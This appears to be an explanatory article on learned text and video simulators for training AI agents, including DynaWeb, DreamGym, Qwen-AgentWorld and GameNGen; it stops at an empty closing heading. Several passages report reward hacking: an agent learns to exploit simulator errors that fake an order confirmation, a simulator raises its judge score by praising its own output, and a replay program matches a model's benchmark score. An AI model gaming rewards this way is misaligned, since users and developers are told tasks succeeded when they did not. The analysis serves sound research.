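# Learned simulators of websites, software and games for training AI agents

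## What a learned simulator is and why agents are trained in one

A learned simulator is a model that predicts what a website, program or game will show after someone acts on it. AI agents carry out tasks by clicking, typing and issuing commands, and a learned simulator lets developers train them without connecting them to the real website or program. Text simulators output text, such as a page description or the contents of a terminal, while video simulators output image frames. Researchers also call both kinds world models, a name familiar from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper "World Models".

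### One step in a simulated shop

Suppose an agent has to buy a desk lamp from an online shop. It receives the product page as text, including the line "[1582] Add to Cart" (the button and its number come from *WebArena*, a set of practice websites for agents; Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The agent outputs the command "click [1582]". On the real site, the browser would send a request, and the shop's server would add a row to its database and return a new page with a "1" beside the cart. In a learned simulator, a language model replaces the server. It receives the product page and the command, and generates the text of the page that the shop would plausibly have returned. The agent then uses that page to choose its next action. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents this way and calls its language model a "learned web server".

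Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this exchange. The state is everything true of the environment at one moment, including the cart, the stock levels, the saved address and the rest of the database. The agent sees only part of the state, called the observation, which here is the current page. Web agents often receive the page as an accessibility tree, a structured text list of its elements with each one's role, text and properties. An action is one command from a permitted set, such as click, type, scroll, go back or stop. The transition is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and on a real shop the site's code determines that rule. The reward is a number that scores the result. When a WebArena task asks for an order, the reward function checks whether the order was placed, so an agent that only claims success gets no reward.

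The agent is the system that acts. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has seen so far, and is usually a neural network in the systems discussed here. A rollout is the sequence of observations and actions from the first page to the last. It is called an imagined rollout if a simulator supplied the pages.

In symbols, the real environment computes a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ from the old state and the action, and shows the agent an observation $o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$. The simulator that Ding and colleagues built replaces both operations with one prediction,

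$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t, a_t, q),$$

where $q$ is the task, $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and the hat marks a predicted page. Each new page depends on the previous predicted page, and no database sits behind it. The lamp stays in the cart only as long as the generated text goes on mentioning it.

### Two ways to train a policy

Supervised fine-tuning uses recorded demonstrations from people or a stronger model. For each recorded step, training adjusts the policy's weights to make the demonstrator's action more probable given what the demonstrator saw. This needs no environment once the recordings exist. Yang (2026) writes in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents that learn only from demonstrations often fail on tasks unlike the recorded ones, and that expert demonstrations are expensive to collect. *Agentic Environment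 Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), adds that a fixed dataset has a fixed difficulty, so it may be too hard for the model at the start of training and too easy to teach it anything later.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt tasks and makes the actions in its better attempts more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right],$$

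the average total reward under policy $\pi$, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then shifts probability toward what the policy did in the successful attempts. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected return and uses that estimate as the baseline. Both methods limit how far one update can move the policy away from the version that produced the rollouts.

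This takes a lot of interaction. One pass through a thousand tasks, with eight attempts per task and fifteen steps per attempt, requires 120,000 page loads, and the next pass needs new attempts from the updated policy.

### The Dyna loop

The idea of meeting part of that demand from a learned model is much older than language models. Richard Sutton called his version Dyna and described it in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). In the terms used above, the loop runs as follows:

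1. Act: the agent takes an action in the real environment.
2. Record: the system stores the observation, the action, and the new observation and reward that followed.
3. Fit the model: training adjusts the simulator so that its prediction for that observation and action comes closer to the recorded outcome.
4. Imagine: the policy chooses actions, and the simulator supplies the outcomes and rewards.
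5. Update the policy: the same learning rule processes the real and the imagined experience.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the updated policy.

An experiment in a small maze shows how much real experience the fourth step can save. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton placed a learner in a six-by-nine grid with a reward only at the goal, and gave it zero, ten or a hundred imagined steps for each real one. With a hundred, the learner generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the learner without imagined steps had learned only the final move before the goal, while the one with a hundred already had a policy for much of the maze, because imagined experience had spread the goal's value back through squares it had visited once.

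Sutton then changed the maze so that the learned model was out of date. In one test he let three Dyna systems learn a short path, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. One system earned almost no further reward. The other two, which kept a separate value estimate for each action in each state, found the new route after about 800 steps. In another test he left the old route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. The only system that found it gave itself a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time.

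The two tests involve opposite errors. If the model still contains a path that is now blocked, it leads the agent into a wall, and the collision provides data that can correct the model. An agent whose model lacks a shortcut keeps succeeding by the long route, so it never collects the data that would reveal the error. Correcting either error requires the agent to keep acting in the real maze.

Current systems often drop that condition. Ding and colleagues fitted their simulator to an existing collection of recorded web interactions, then trained the policy on a random mix of imagined rollouts and real expert demonstrations. This is Dyna-style training in that the policy learns from both real and imagined experience, but steps 1 to 3 happen only once, beforehand. New behaviour that the policy learns in the simulator is not tried on a real site to test the simulator's predictions. Yang argues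 for continuing to interact occasionally with the real environment, to improve both the simulator and the agent.

### Training in a simulator and looking ahead with one

A simulator can also help an agent choose its next action without changing the agent's policy. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called WebDreamer that does this. In one example, an agent on a shopping site has three candidate actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. A language model describes what each action would lead to. A language model also scores each imagined outcome as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it on the actual site, reads the page that comes back and repeats the process.

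WebDreamer, with GPT-4o as the simulator, raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena with tasks that require looking at images. An agent that explored by visiting the actual pages and backtracking reached 26.2%, but it was slower. On the classified-ads site, it took about 750 seconds per task, compared with about 184 for WebDreamer and 68 for the plain agent.

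Reinforcement learning researchers call lookahead "decision-time planning" and training on imagined experience "background planning". Prediction errors have more lasting effects in training. During lookahead, a wrong prediction can cause a wrong click, perhaps with serious consequences, but the next real page replaces the prediction and the policy's weights don't change. In training, a wrong prediction changes the weights, which the agent then uses in every later task. Training also tends to need longer chains of prediction. Gu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead worked best, but an imagined rollout has to reach the end of the task before anyone can tell whether the agent completed it. Good results from lookahead are therefore weak evidence that the same simulator would be good for training.

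### Why developers avoid live sites

Some actions on the web cannot be undone. Gu and colleagues note that a single shopping site has many of them, including submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. An agent learning by trial and error will try things that no customer would. Ding and colleagues list unintended purchases, account changes and data submissions as risks of training on the live web. Yang raises the same concern about agents that practise inside a person's real account, where both money and private data are exposed.

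Live sites are also awkward to learn from because they present CAPTCHAs to bots and their content changes without warning, as Zhou and colleagues note. A method like GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and the comparison is not meaningful if the page changed between them. Outsiders also cannot reset a live site. In the VisualWebArena test, the software returned the backtracking agent to an earlier page by resetting the whole site and replaying the actions up to that point, which is possible only on a private copy.

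Slow environments can also make learning unstable, according to Yang. When rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, the policy has already been updated many times, so the learning rule has to correct for the difference between the policy that acted and the one now being trained. The correction factor can grow or vanish exponentially with the number of updates in between, which causes the instability. Yang's main examples are outside the web, in work such as machine learning engineering, where one action may mean training a model for days.

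Most of these are reasons to avoid live sites, and they equally support using a private copy of a site or an environment written as ordinary program code. But each copy has to be built, and Li and colleagues describe manual construction as resource-intensive and narrow in the situations it covers. A simulator that has learned from many websites can at least attempt a page for a site that nobody has copied. Speed is a less certain advantage, because every simulated page requires a call to a model. In WebDreamer, simulating and scoring more than doubled the time per task compared with the plain agent.

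The drawback is that the simulator can be wrong, and training can teach the agent to exploit its errors. Training improves the policy's return in the simulator, $\hat{J}(\pi)$, which may differ from its return on the real site, $J(\pi)$. Suppose the simulated shop occasionally responds to a click on "Add to Cart" with an order confirmation, skipping address and payment. If one attempt in a group of eight triggers this error and is rewarded, GRPO gives it a score of about +2.6, compared with +1.7 for each success when two attempts succeed. The rarer the error is within the group, the more strongly the update reinforces each attempt that triggers it. After enough updates, the agent clicks "Add to Cart" and stops, so it fails to buy the lamp on the real site.

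Researchers call this model exploitation. The policy scores well because of the simulator's errors but does not do well in the real environment. With a real shop, checking the database would reveal the exploit immediately. In *DynaWeb*, though, the reward for an imagined rollout comes from a model's assessment of whether the agent completed the task. A language model used this way is called a judge, and here it has only predicted pages to assess.

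Many simulator errors are harmless, such as an invented product description that doesn't change which button the agent clicks. So fidelity (how closely the simulator's responses match the real environment's) differs from transfer (how much of what the agent learned still holds in the real environment).

### The test suites

To measure transfer, researchers run the trained agent in a real environment, by which they usually mean either live websites or a working copy in a sandbox. Three suites recur:

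- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted, fully working sites, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. Most checks compare the agent's answer with a reference or inspect the site's own data.
- WebVoyager, from He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, Amazon and GitHub among them. People or a multimodal model judge success from screenshots and the agent's answer.
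- OSWorld, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, has 369 tasks in real desktop applications. They run in virtual machines that software can restore to a saved starting point, and a script written for each task checks the outcome.

None of these benchmarks is fully reliable. On WebVoyager, He and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, so small gaps between agents mean little. The sandboxed suites have a different weakness, which is that a program can score well by repeating recorded actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested a program that replayed the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's earlier success on each task, without looking at the screen. It scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for the model it copied. On the group's own benchmark, which varies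 the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the replay scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

D'Oro and colleagues did not report a replay on WebArena, but their argument should apply there because WebArena also resets to a fixed state and responds deterministically. A higher score after simulator training shows that something carried over to the test environment, but that may be a memorised route through one copy of a shop. A single success rate on a fixed starting state cannot rule this out.

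## How language models simulate websites, terminals and apps

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so it can stand in for any program whose behaviour can be put into text. It receives instructions describing the environment, a record of the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, and it generates the next observation. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, writes the prediction as

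$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}),$$

where $c$ is the instructions, $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are all observations and actions up to now, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Developers who only prompt a model leave $\theta$ alone and put everything the model needs to know into $c$. Developers who train one also adjust $\theta$. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, did so by minimising

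$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})\right]$$

over recorded trajectories, meaning recorded sequences of observations and actions. This loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact text that the real environment returned. It weights every token equally, whether the token belongs to the button the agent needs or to an advertisement.

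### One command and one click

In an example from the Qwen Team's simulator, an agent setting up a web server enters `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. The command requests data from the server and passes the reply to a Python tool that formats it. Node.js, which the server needs to run, is missing, so the model infers that the server never started and that nothing is listening on port 3000. The `-s` flag makes curl fail silently, so the Python tool would receive empty input and print a specific error about invalid JSON. A simulator given only the command could not predict this error, because nothing in the command shows that Node.js is missing.

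The simulated output also depends on time, because each terminal action includes a waiting period. In a demonstration from the same simulator's prompt, an agent runs `git clone` to copy a code repository and at first sees only a line announcing the copy. It then sends an empty action with a three-second wait, and the next observation shows the progress counts and a new command prompt.

A language model can simulate a web page that is well formed but wrong. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from its system, UI-Simulator. The agent is reading a thread in the deep learning section of a Reddit-like site and outputs "click [605]" to follow a link labelled "Forums". The real site would list all its forums. The simulator instead generated a page titled "Deep Learning Forums", with threads on neural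 networks and research trends, because it carried the topic of the old page into the new one. The generated page also has "Sign Up" and "Login" links, although the previous page showed a logged-in user's name. Every line is valid accessibility-tree text, and an agent could keep clicking through the page without any sign of an error.

### Prompting a general model

Prompting a language model to act as the environment requires the least real data. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, which imitates software that agents operate through tools, such as an airline's booking system. Its prompt contains the tool specifications, the rules the agent must follow, the expected input and output formats, and one example trajectory.

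In one case, the agent asks for a customer's details, but the example trajectory contains no such request. The simulator generates reasoning that identifies this gap and calls for a plausible reply. The reply reuses reservation details from the conversation and adds invented ones, including a date of birth and a membership level. There is no customer database to check these details against, so they hold true in the simulated airline for as long as they remain in the model's context.

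Simia works in two modes. To produce data for supervised fine-tuning, a language model generates a whole trajectory in a single call, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the replies. The agent being trained takes no part, so the model only simulates responses to actions it wrote itself. Li, Inan and colleagues expanded 76 office tasks into 30,000 trajectories this way, and about 5,000 airline and retail trajectories into 90,000. Before generation, a language model discards incomplete or illogical seed trajectories. Afterwards, ordinary code repairs broken JSON and removes trajectories that call unlisted tools. These checks cannot detect a well-formed reply that the real system would never give.

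For reinforcement learning, the simulator has to respond to the agent's own actions. OpenAI's o4-mini does this one turn at a time, and its prompt contains the tool specifications, the interaction so far and one reference trajectory.

UI-Simulator also prompts a general model, GPT-4o-mini, but leaves some actions to ordinary code. When a click opens a new page, the model first predicts an overview, such as a results page for the word "sneakers". It then drafts the page's content in plain prose and finally converts the draft into a structured page, giving each element a position on the screen. Wang and colleagues separated the steps because a single prompt tended to produce the same common content repeatedly.

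Code handles typing, scrolling and going back, since their effects are predictable. Typing appends the text to the chosen box. Scrolling moves a window 1,080 pixels high over an unchanged page, and the agent sees every element at least partly inside the window. The code also keeps a stack of visited pages, so going back returns the agent to exactly the page it left, which a model might change if it had to generate the page again. The code keeps track of only the browser, so whatever the shop's server would have stored still depends on the text that the model generates.

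### Retrieving similar experience

A prompted model has learned how websites generally behave but may have learned little about the one the agent will face. A second version of UI-Simulator looks up recorded examples from the target environment, using 1,647 transitions from WebArena and 683 from AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on Android phones. It searches them by the agent's recent actions and current page, and adds the best match to the prompt. This raised the cost of a simulated web trajectory from about $0.02 to $0.05. It also created a new kind of error. In one case, the agent searched a code-hosting site for "Byte Blaze", and the simulator copied the results of a different search from the retrieved example.

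*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with training in a system called DreamGym. Its "experience model", fine-tuned from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generates simplified descriptions of web pages instead of their HTML. For a shopping task, it lists the page's elements and omits headers, tags and other structure. This simpler format reduces what the model has to learn, and Chen and colleagues argue that agents need varied and causally sensible experience more than perfect realism. Training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 recorded transitions were enough to produce competitive agents.

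At each step, the experience model receives the task, the interaction so far and a few similar past transitions. The system finds these transitions by encoding each state-action pair as a vector and selecting the stored pairs with the highest cosine similarity to the current one. The model then generates a reasoning trace, the next state and a reward. Its training data comes from public recordings, including submissions to the WebArena leaderboard. Another language model explained why the action in each recorded transition led to its result, and the experience model learned to generate both the explanation and the result.

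The store of past experience starts with real recordings and grows with trajectories generated during training, which keeps it relevant to the agent's current behavior. But the model can also retrieve its own earlier mistakes and base new predictions on them.

DreamGym invents new tasks as well. It makes variations on the tasks with the highest variance in reward,

$$\mathcal{V}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r^i - \bar{r})^2,$$

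where $r^i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average over $n$ attempts. With eight attempts, the value is 0.25 if four succeed and 0 if all succeed or all fail. This suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. Chen and colleagues treat mixed results as a sign that a task is feasible but challenging. Strictly, the results show that it is feasible in the simulator, since nobody tries the invented task on the real site.

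### Predicting only what changes

Most actions change only a small part of a page. Clicking "Add to Cart" changes the number beside the cart and leaves hundreds of other lines as they were, so a model trained to reproduce the whole page mostly copies. In DynaWeb, Ding and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two steps. The simulator first describes in words what the action changes, then applies that description to the old page.

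Ding and colleagues built the training data from NNetNav, an existing collection of web recordings. They gave GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the page before and after each recorded action, and it wrote a description of the difference, with its reasoning. They then fine-tuned the same model to produce that reasoning and description from the earlier page and the action alone. They relied on the model's general ability to follow instructions to edit the page, and did not train it for that step. The approach helps less with links that open a different page, because there is little of the old page to keep. Such links made up about 36% of the transitions in their data.

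This simulator also has no access to the history. Its input is the current page, the action and the instructions, so if the agent puts a lamp in the cart and then opens a help page that doesn't show the cart, the simulator no longer has any record of the lamp. Ding and colleagues limited each imagined rollout to five steps to contain the simulator's errors, and started many rollouts partway through recorded tasks so that the agent would still practise the later stages.

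### Training on the open web

Datasets made for particular benchmarks cover few websites. Xiao and colleagues found that earlier web simulators had been trained on between about 4,000 and 70,000 trajectories, mostly from benchmarks. For WebWorld, they took about 680,000 web addresses from language-model training datasets and added popular English and Chinese sites. Only 15.7% of the addresses passed an initial reachability check. Further filters removed pages with banned content and sites that a language model rated poorly for qualities such as interactivity.

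They then collected trajectories in three ways:

- Automatic crawlers chose random actions for 3 to 10 steps per site. This produced 293,000 trajectories.
- Language-model agents explored sites with goals of their own, for up to 30 steps. This produced 38,000.
- Agents carried out tasks that a language model had proposed for each site. Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, which came to 94,000.

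These add up to 425,000. The full dataset of 1.06 million also includes enriched data, such as existing agent recordings, ordinary chat, and the same interactions converted into HTML, XML, Markdown or prose descriptions. The model therefore learned from fewer than 1.06 million separate website visits.

The random crawlers are useful because an agent early in training clicks on the wrong things, and a simulator trained only on successful attempts has little basis for predicting the result. Filtering out transitions in which the page did not change can undo some of this benefit. Xiao and colleagues removed such transitions because they often came from slow loading, and the Qwen Team applied a similar filter to its screen recordings to keep the model from learning to copy the old state whatever the action. But some real clicks do nothing, and a simulator trained on few such examples may predict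 a response to a dead button, which an agent would then learn to press.

WebWorld's input includes up to 30 turns of history. After the main training, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples that include written reasoning about the page, the user's intent and the expected change. It then did better than a model that skipped the main training and was fine-tuned on ten times as many reasoning examples. The model seems to learn how websites behave from the main training's large dataset, and to learn from the reasoning examples mainly how to use that knowledge before it answers.

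### One simulator for seven kinds of environment

Qwen-AgentWorld extends the approach to seven domains: web pages, search engines, terminals, software engineering, Android apps, desktop systems and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and external services. The simulator represents all seven as text, using accessibility trees or similar lists of elements for screens. The Qwen Team drew on more than 10 million trajectories from its own sandboxes and virtual machines, public logs and its earlier work on agents.

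Training has three stages. In the first, continual pre-training, a general model learns to predict the next token in recorded interactions and in specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. The specialist texts provide knowledge that the simulations need, such as medical content for a hospital system. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples with explicit reasoning. To produce these, a general reasoning model made three attempts at each prediction and a judge picked the best. The team dropped the example if the best attempt scored too low.

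The last stage is reinforcement learning, drawing on a pool of about 92,000 examples. The simulator is the policy, its action is the predicted observation, and the reward measures how good the prediction is. A judge compares the prediction with the recorded output and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, code also checks whether the prediction is correct. The team gave the judge's score nine times the weight of the code check, and kept the code check partly because the simulator had learned to raise its score by praising its own output.

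Other rewards worked less well. Asking the judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment barely trained the model. When a prediction matches the recording almost exactly, the judge has no sound basis for telling them apart, so its answer is nearly random. Training collapsed when it used several turns from the same trajectory, because the examples shared most of their text, so the team used only one turn from each trajectory.

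Recorded tool use contains many turns that teach almost nothing. Some tools simply return their input. If the simulator trained on all of these turns equally, much of the learning signal would go into copying. Deleting them would break the record, since later turns may refer to them. The Qwen Team instead left them in the input and excluded most of their tokens from the loss. It identified them by comparing the words in the action, $W_{\text{act}}$, with those in the observation, $W_{\text{obs}}$:

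$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_{\text{act}} \cap W_{\text{obs}}|}{|W_{\text{act}}|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|W_{\text{obs}} \setminus W_{\text{act}}|}{|W_{\text{obs}}|}.$$

If an action is "think check the logs" and the reply is "thought check the logs", 75% of the reply's words repeat the action and 25% are new. The turn therefore counts as an echo, and only 5% of its tokens enter the loss. When a command reads a file, the reply contains mostly new words, so all of its tokens enter the loss.

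Even a well-trained simulator has no information about what is on a particular computer. If an agent lists the files in a folder that nobody has described, the model has to make them up. The prompt can therefore include an initial state. In one terminal example, the initial state lists the operating system, the versions of Python, Node.js and other software, the free disk space and the working folder. For tools, it can include a database's contents and permissions. The Qwen Team calls state "the bottleneck" and reports that agents benefited less from training when the initial state lacked detail.

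The initial state matters especially for methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task. If the simulator invents the missing files separately for each attempt, the agent may succeed in one because the file it needed happened to exist, and the update then rewards luck. A detailed description of the initial state makes the attempts comparable, although the simulator still has to follow it consistently throughout each one.

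The prompt can also specify what should happen. One example prompt limits free disk space to 2 GB and requires the installation of a large package to fail while unpacking. Developers can use such instructions to give agents practice with rare failures. The simulator will follow the instructions whether or not the real system would behave that way, so whoever writes them becomes responsible for making them realistic.

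### Where the reward comes from

A text simulator lacks the kind of database that a script can check in WebArena, so it needs another way to decide whether the agent succeeded. In Simia, o4-mini reads the finished trajectory and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure. DynaWeb also has a model give a 0 or 1 at the end. DreamGym's experience model predicts the reward along with the next state, and gives 1 only at the final step of a successful attempt.

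Even a very accurate judge could accept a false order confirmation, because the predicted pages show that the order went through. To catch the error, the judge would have to assess whether a real shop would have responded that way. In Simia and DreamGym, the same model generates the responses and the reward, so a mistake about how the environment works may affect both.

UI-Simulator produces training data without scoring. A stronger agent explores the simulated pages with no fixed task, setting short-term goals as it goes. A model then summarises what the agent did and turns the summary into a user instruction, so that the trajectory becomes a demonstration of that instruction. These demonstrations suit supervised fine-tuning, but they include no failed attempts for reinforcement learning to compare with successful ones. WebWorld also predicts only pages, and its builders used it to generate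 trajectories for fine-tuning.

The Qwen Team brought back some independent checking. For each simulated office or computer task, it also generated a list of conditions that the final state should meet. For search tasks, it built databases of invented facts, each with 300 to 500 rows, and queried them to get the correct answers. The simulator then acted as the search engine, with instructions not to reveal the answer in its results. Because the reference answer is set before the agent begins, a misleading search result cannot change it. If the simulator gets a fact wrong, an agent that believes the result will usually lose the reward. The simulator could still leak the answer, since it has seen it.

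| System | Data from real environments | Output format | Memory of history | Reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simia | 76 to about 5,000 seed trajectories per collection | Tool replies in text or JSON | Whole interaction | Verdict of the simulating model, 0 or 1; none for fine-tuning data |
| UI-Simulator | None, or 1,647 web and 683 Android transitions | Accessibility tree with screen positions | Current page, summaries of earlier steps and a stack of visited pages | None; a model writes the task afterwards |
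| DreamGym | Thousands of public recorded transitions | Simplified list of page elements | Whole interaction and similar past examples | Predicted with each new state |
| DynaWeb | NNetNav web recordings | Description of changes, applied to an accessibility tree | Current page only | Verdict of a model, 0 or 1 |
| WebWorld | 425,000 collected trajectories; 1.06 million with enriched data | Accessibility tree, HTML, XML, Markdown or prose | Up to 30 turns | None |
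| Qwen-AgentWorld | More than 10 million trajectories | Tool replies, terminal text, accessibility trees and Android screen lists | Whole interaction | Generated conditions for each task; database answers for search |

Simia needs only a handful of examples and receives the whole interaction as input, while DynaWeb's trained model receives a single page. If a task depends on something the agent did ten steps earlier, how much of the interaction the simulator receives may matter more than the number of recordings, because more data does not by itself give it a longer memory.

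## How video models simulate games and screens

A video simulator does the same job as a text simulator, except that each observation is an image. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as one that predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and actions, the latest action and any extra instruction, such as a text prompt. In a game, the action might be a key press, and the model has about a twentieth of a second to generate the next frame. Developers often start from a generator that makes images or short clips from a prompt and accepts no input while it runs.

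### Making a video generator respond to actions

Most recent systems use diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to estimate how to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several denoising steps. It often works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

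To make such a network respond to a player, developers add recent frames and actions to its input and train it on recorded play. If doors in the recordings open after a certain key press, the network learns to draw an opening door when it receives a frame showing a closed door and that key press.

An interactive model also has to generate video in order, one frame or a short block of frames at a time, using only what came before and adding each result to the input for the next. An ordinary video generator makes all the frames of a clip together, so an early frame can depend on a later one. This doesn't work for a game, because later frames depend on key presses that the player hasn't made yet.

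Running dozens of denoising steps per frame would be too slow for play, so many developers use distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SolarWM*, applied the whole conversion to video generators with 5 to 33 billion parameters. They first trained each generator on clips labelled with camera movements, with access to every frame. Then they restricted it to earlier frames, taken from real video. Finally, they trained it on sequences it had generated itself, because in use it has to continue from its own output. The training clips lasted five seconds, and they report rollouts lasting from minutes to hours. But the controls are camera movements, so a long rollout mainly shows that the image quality lasts, and is only weak evidence that a door the player opened will still be open later.

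A simulator should reproduce some of a game's delays. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to States*, point out that the view should turn as soon as the player moves the mouse, but a sword should hit only after it has swung. The methods they reviewed shorten the wait for the next frame but leave the timing of outcomes to what the model has learned from video. Software has similar delays, and an agent trained in a simulator where every page loads instantly might not learn to wait for a slow one.

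### DOOM from an image generator

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) followed this process to build GameNGen, a simulator of the shooting game DOOM, described in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. They first used PPO to train an agent on the real game for 50 million steps. They recorded the agent throughout training, so the data ranges from random key presses to skilled play. They then trained the simulator on about 70 million recorded examples.

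The simulator itself is a modified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which normally draws pictures from text. Valevski and colleagues removed the text input and put the key presses in its place. The past frames enter as latents. Each patch of eight by eight pixels, which holds 192 colour values, becomes four numbers. The network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v - v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o_{<n}, a_{<n}) \right\rVert^2\right], \qquad x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon.$$

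Here $x_0$ is the latent of the true next frame, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\tau$ sets the noise level. The frame is almost clean when $\bar\alpha_\tau$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. The target $v$ is a fixed combination of frame and noise, so a good estimate of $v$ gives a good estimate of the clean frame. The terms $o_{<n}$ and $a_{<n}$ are the past frames and key presses, 64 of each, or 3.2 seconds of play.

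When a person plays, the 64 frames are the model's own earlier output. The model denoises each new frame in four 10-millisecond steps and decodes it in another 10 milliseconds, which gives 20 frames per second on a single chip. Using 64 steps did not improve the image. Valevski and colleagues suggest that few steps are enough because DOOM's images have limited variety and the previous frames already determine most of the next one. A distilled version needed only one step and could reach 50 frames per second, with somewhat lower image quality.

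The first obstacle was drift. The model was trained on past frames from the real game, but during play it had to work from frames it had generated itself, which contained small errors. These errors accumulated with each new frame, and image quality fell quickly after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past frames during training and giving the network the amount of noise as an input. The network learned to generate a clean frame from flawed ones, and image quality stopped falling.

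They measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Given real past frames, GameNGen scored 29.4 for the next one, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels. When it ran on its own frames, the simulated and real games soon diverged, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. Frame-by-frame scores then say little about whether the simulation is still plausible.

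Ten human raters compared short clips of the simulation with clips of the real game. They picked out the real one 58% of the time when the clips lasted 1.6 seconds and 60% of the time when they lasted 3.2 seconds. They did no better than chance on three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of simulated play. The researchers, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often tell it from the real game within seconds of play. The test is good evidence that noise in training prevents visual decay, but the clips were too short to test whether a monster the player left alive is still in its room a minute later.

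Image quality rose steeply from one past frame to two, but longer histories helped surprisingly little, and the gains levelled off well before 64 frames. Much of the game's state nevertheless lasted far longer than three seconds, probably because DOOM shows health and ammunition in a bar at the bottom of the screen, so the model can copy the numbers from one frame to the next. Enemies behind walls are not on screen to be copied, and GameNGen loses their positions after a few seconds, according to heise online's news report *Genie 3*.

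### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Valevski and colleagues had a record of every key press because they ran the game themselves. Most gameplay videos on the internet show only the screen. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way to train on such videos by having a model infer the actions:

1. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes.
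2. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, and has to predict the next frame.
3. Training reduces the decoder's error, so the code comes to carry the most useful information about what changed.

Eight codes amount to three bits, far too few to describe a frame. The encoder can only do well by using them for changes that recur throughout the videos, such as a character jumping or moving left. But the method doesn't separate the player's choices from other frequent changes, so a code could also represent movement that the player didn't cause.

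A separate model learns to generate the next frame from the past frames and the code. It represents each frame as a grid of tokens and fills in the missing tokens over 25 passes, a process loosely similar to denoising. When a person plays, they supply a number from 0 to 7, and the encoder is no longer needed. Nobody knows in advance which number means "jump", but Bruce and colleagues found that each number kept its meaning across scenes. They compare the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller.

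Genie was trained on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, at 10 frames per second and a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels. The finished model had about 11 billion parameters and could start generating from a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch. It worked with 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, at a time.

This method suits a platform game better than a desktop. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a user can click in about two million places or type any text. With only eight codes, most of those actions would have to share a code.

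### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

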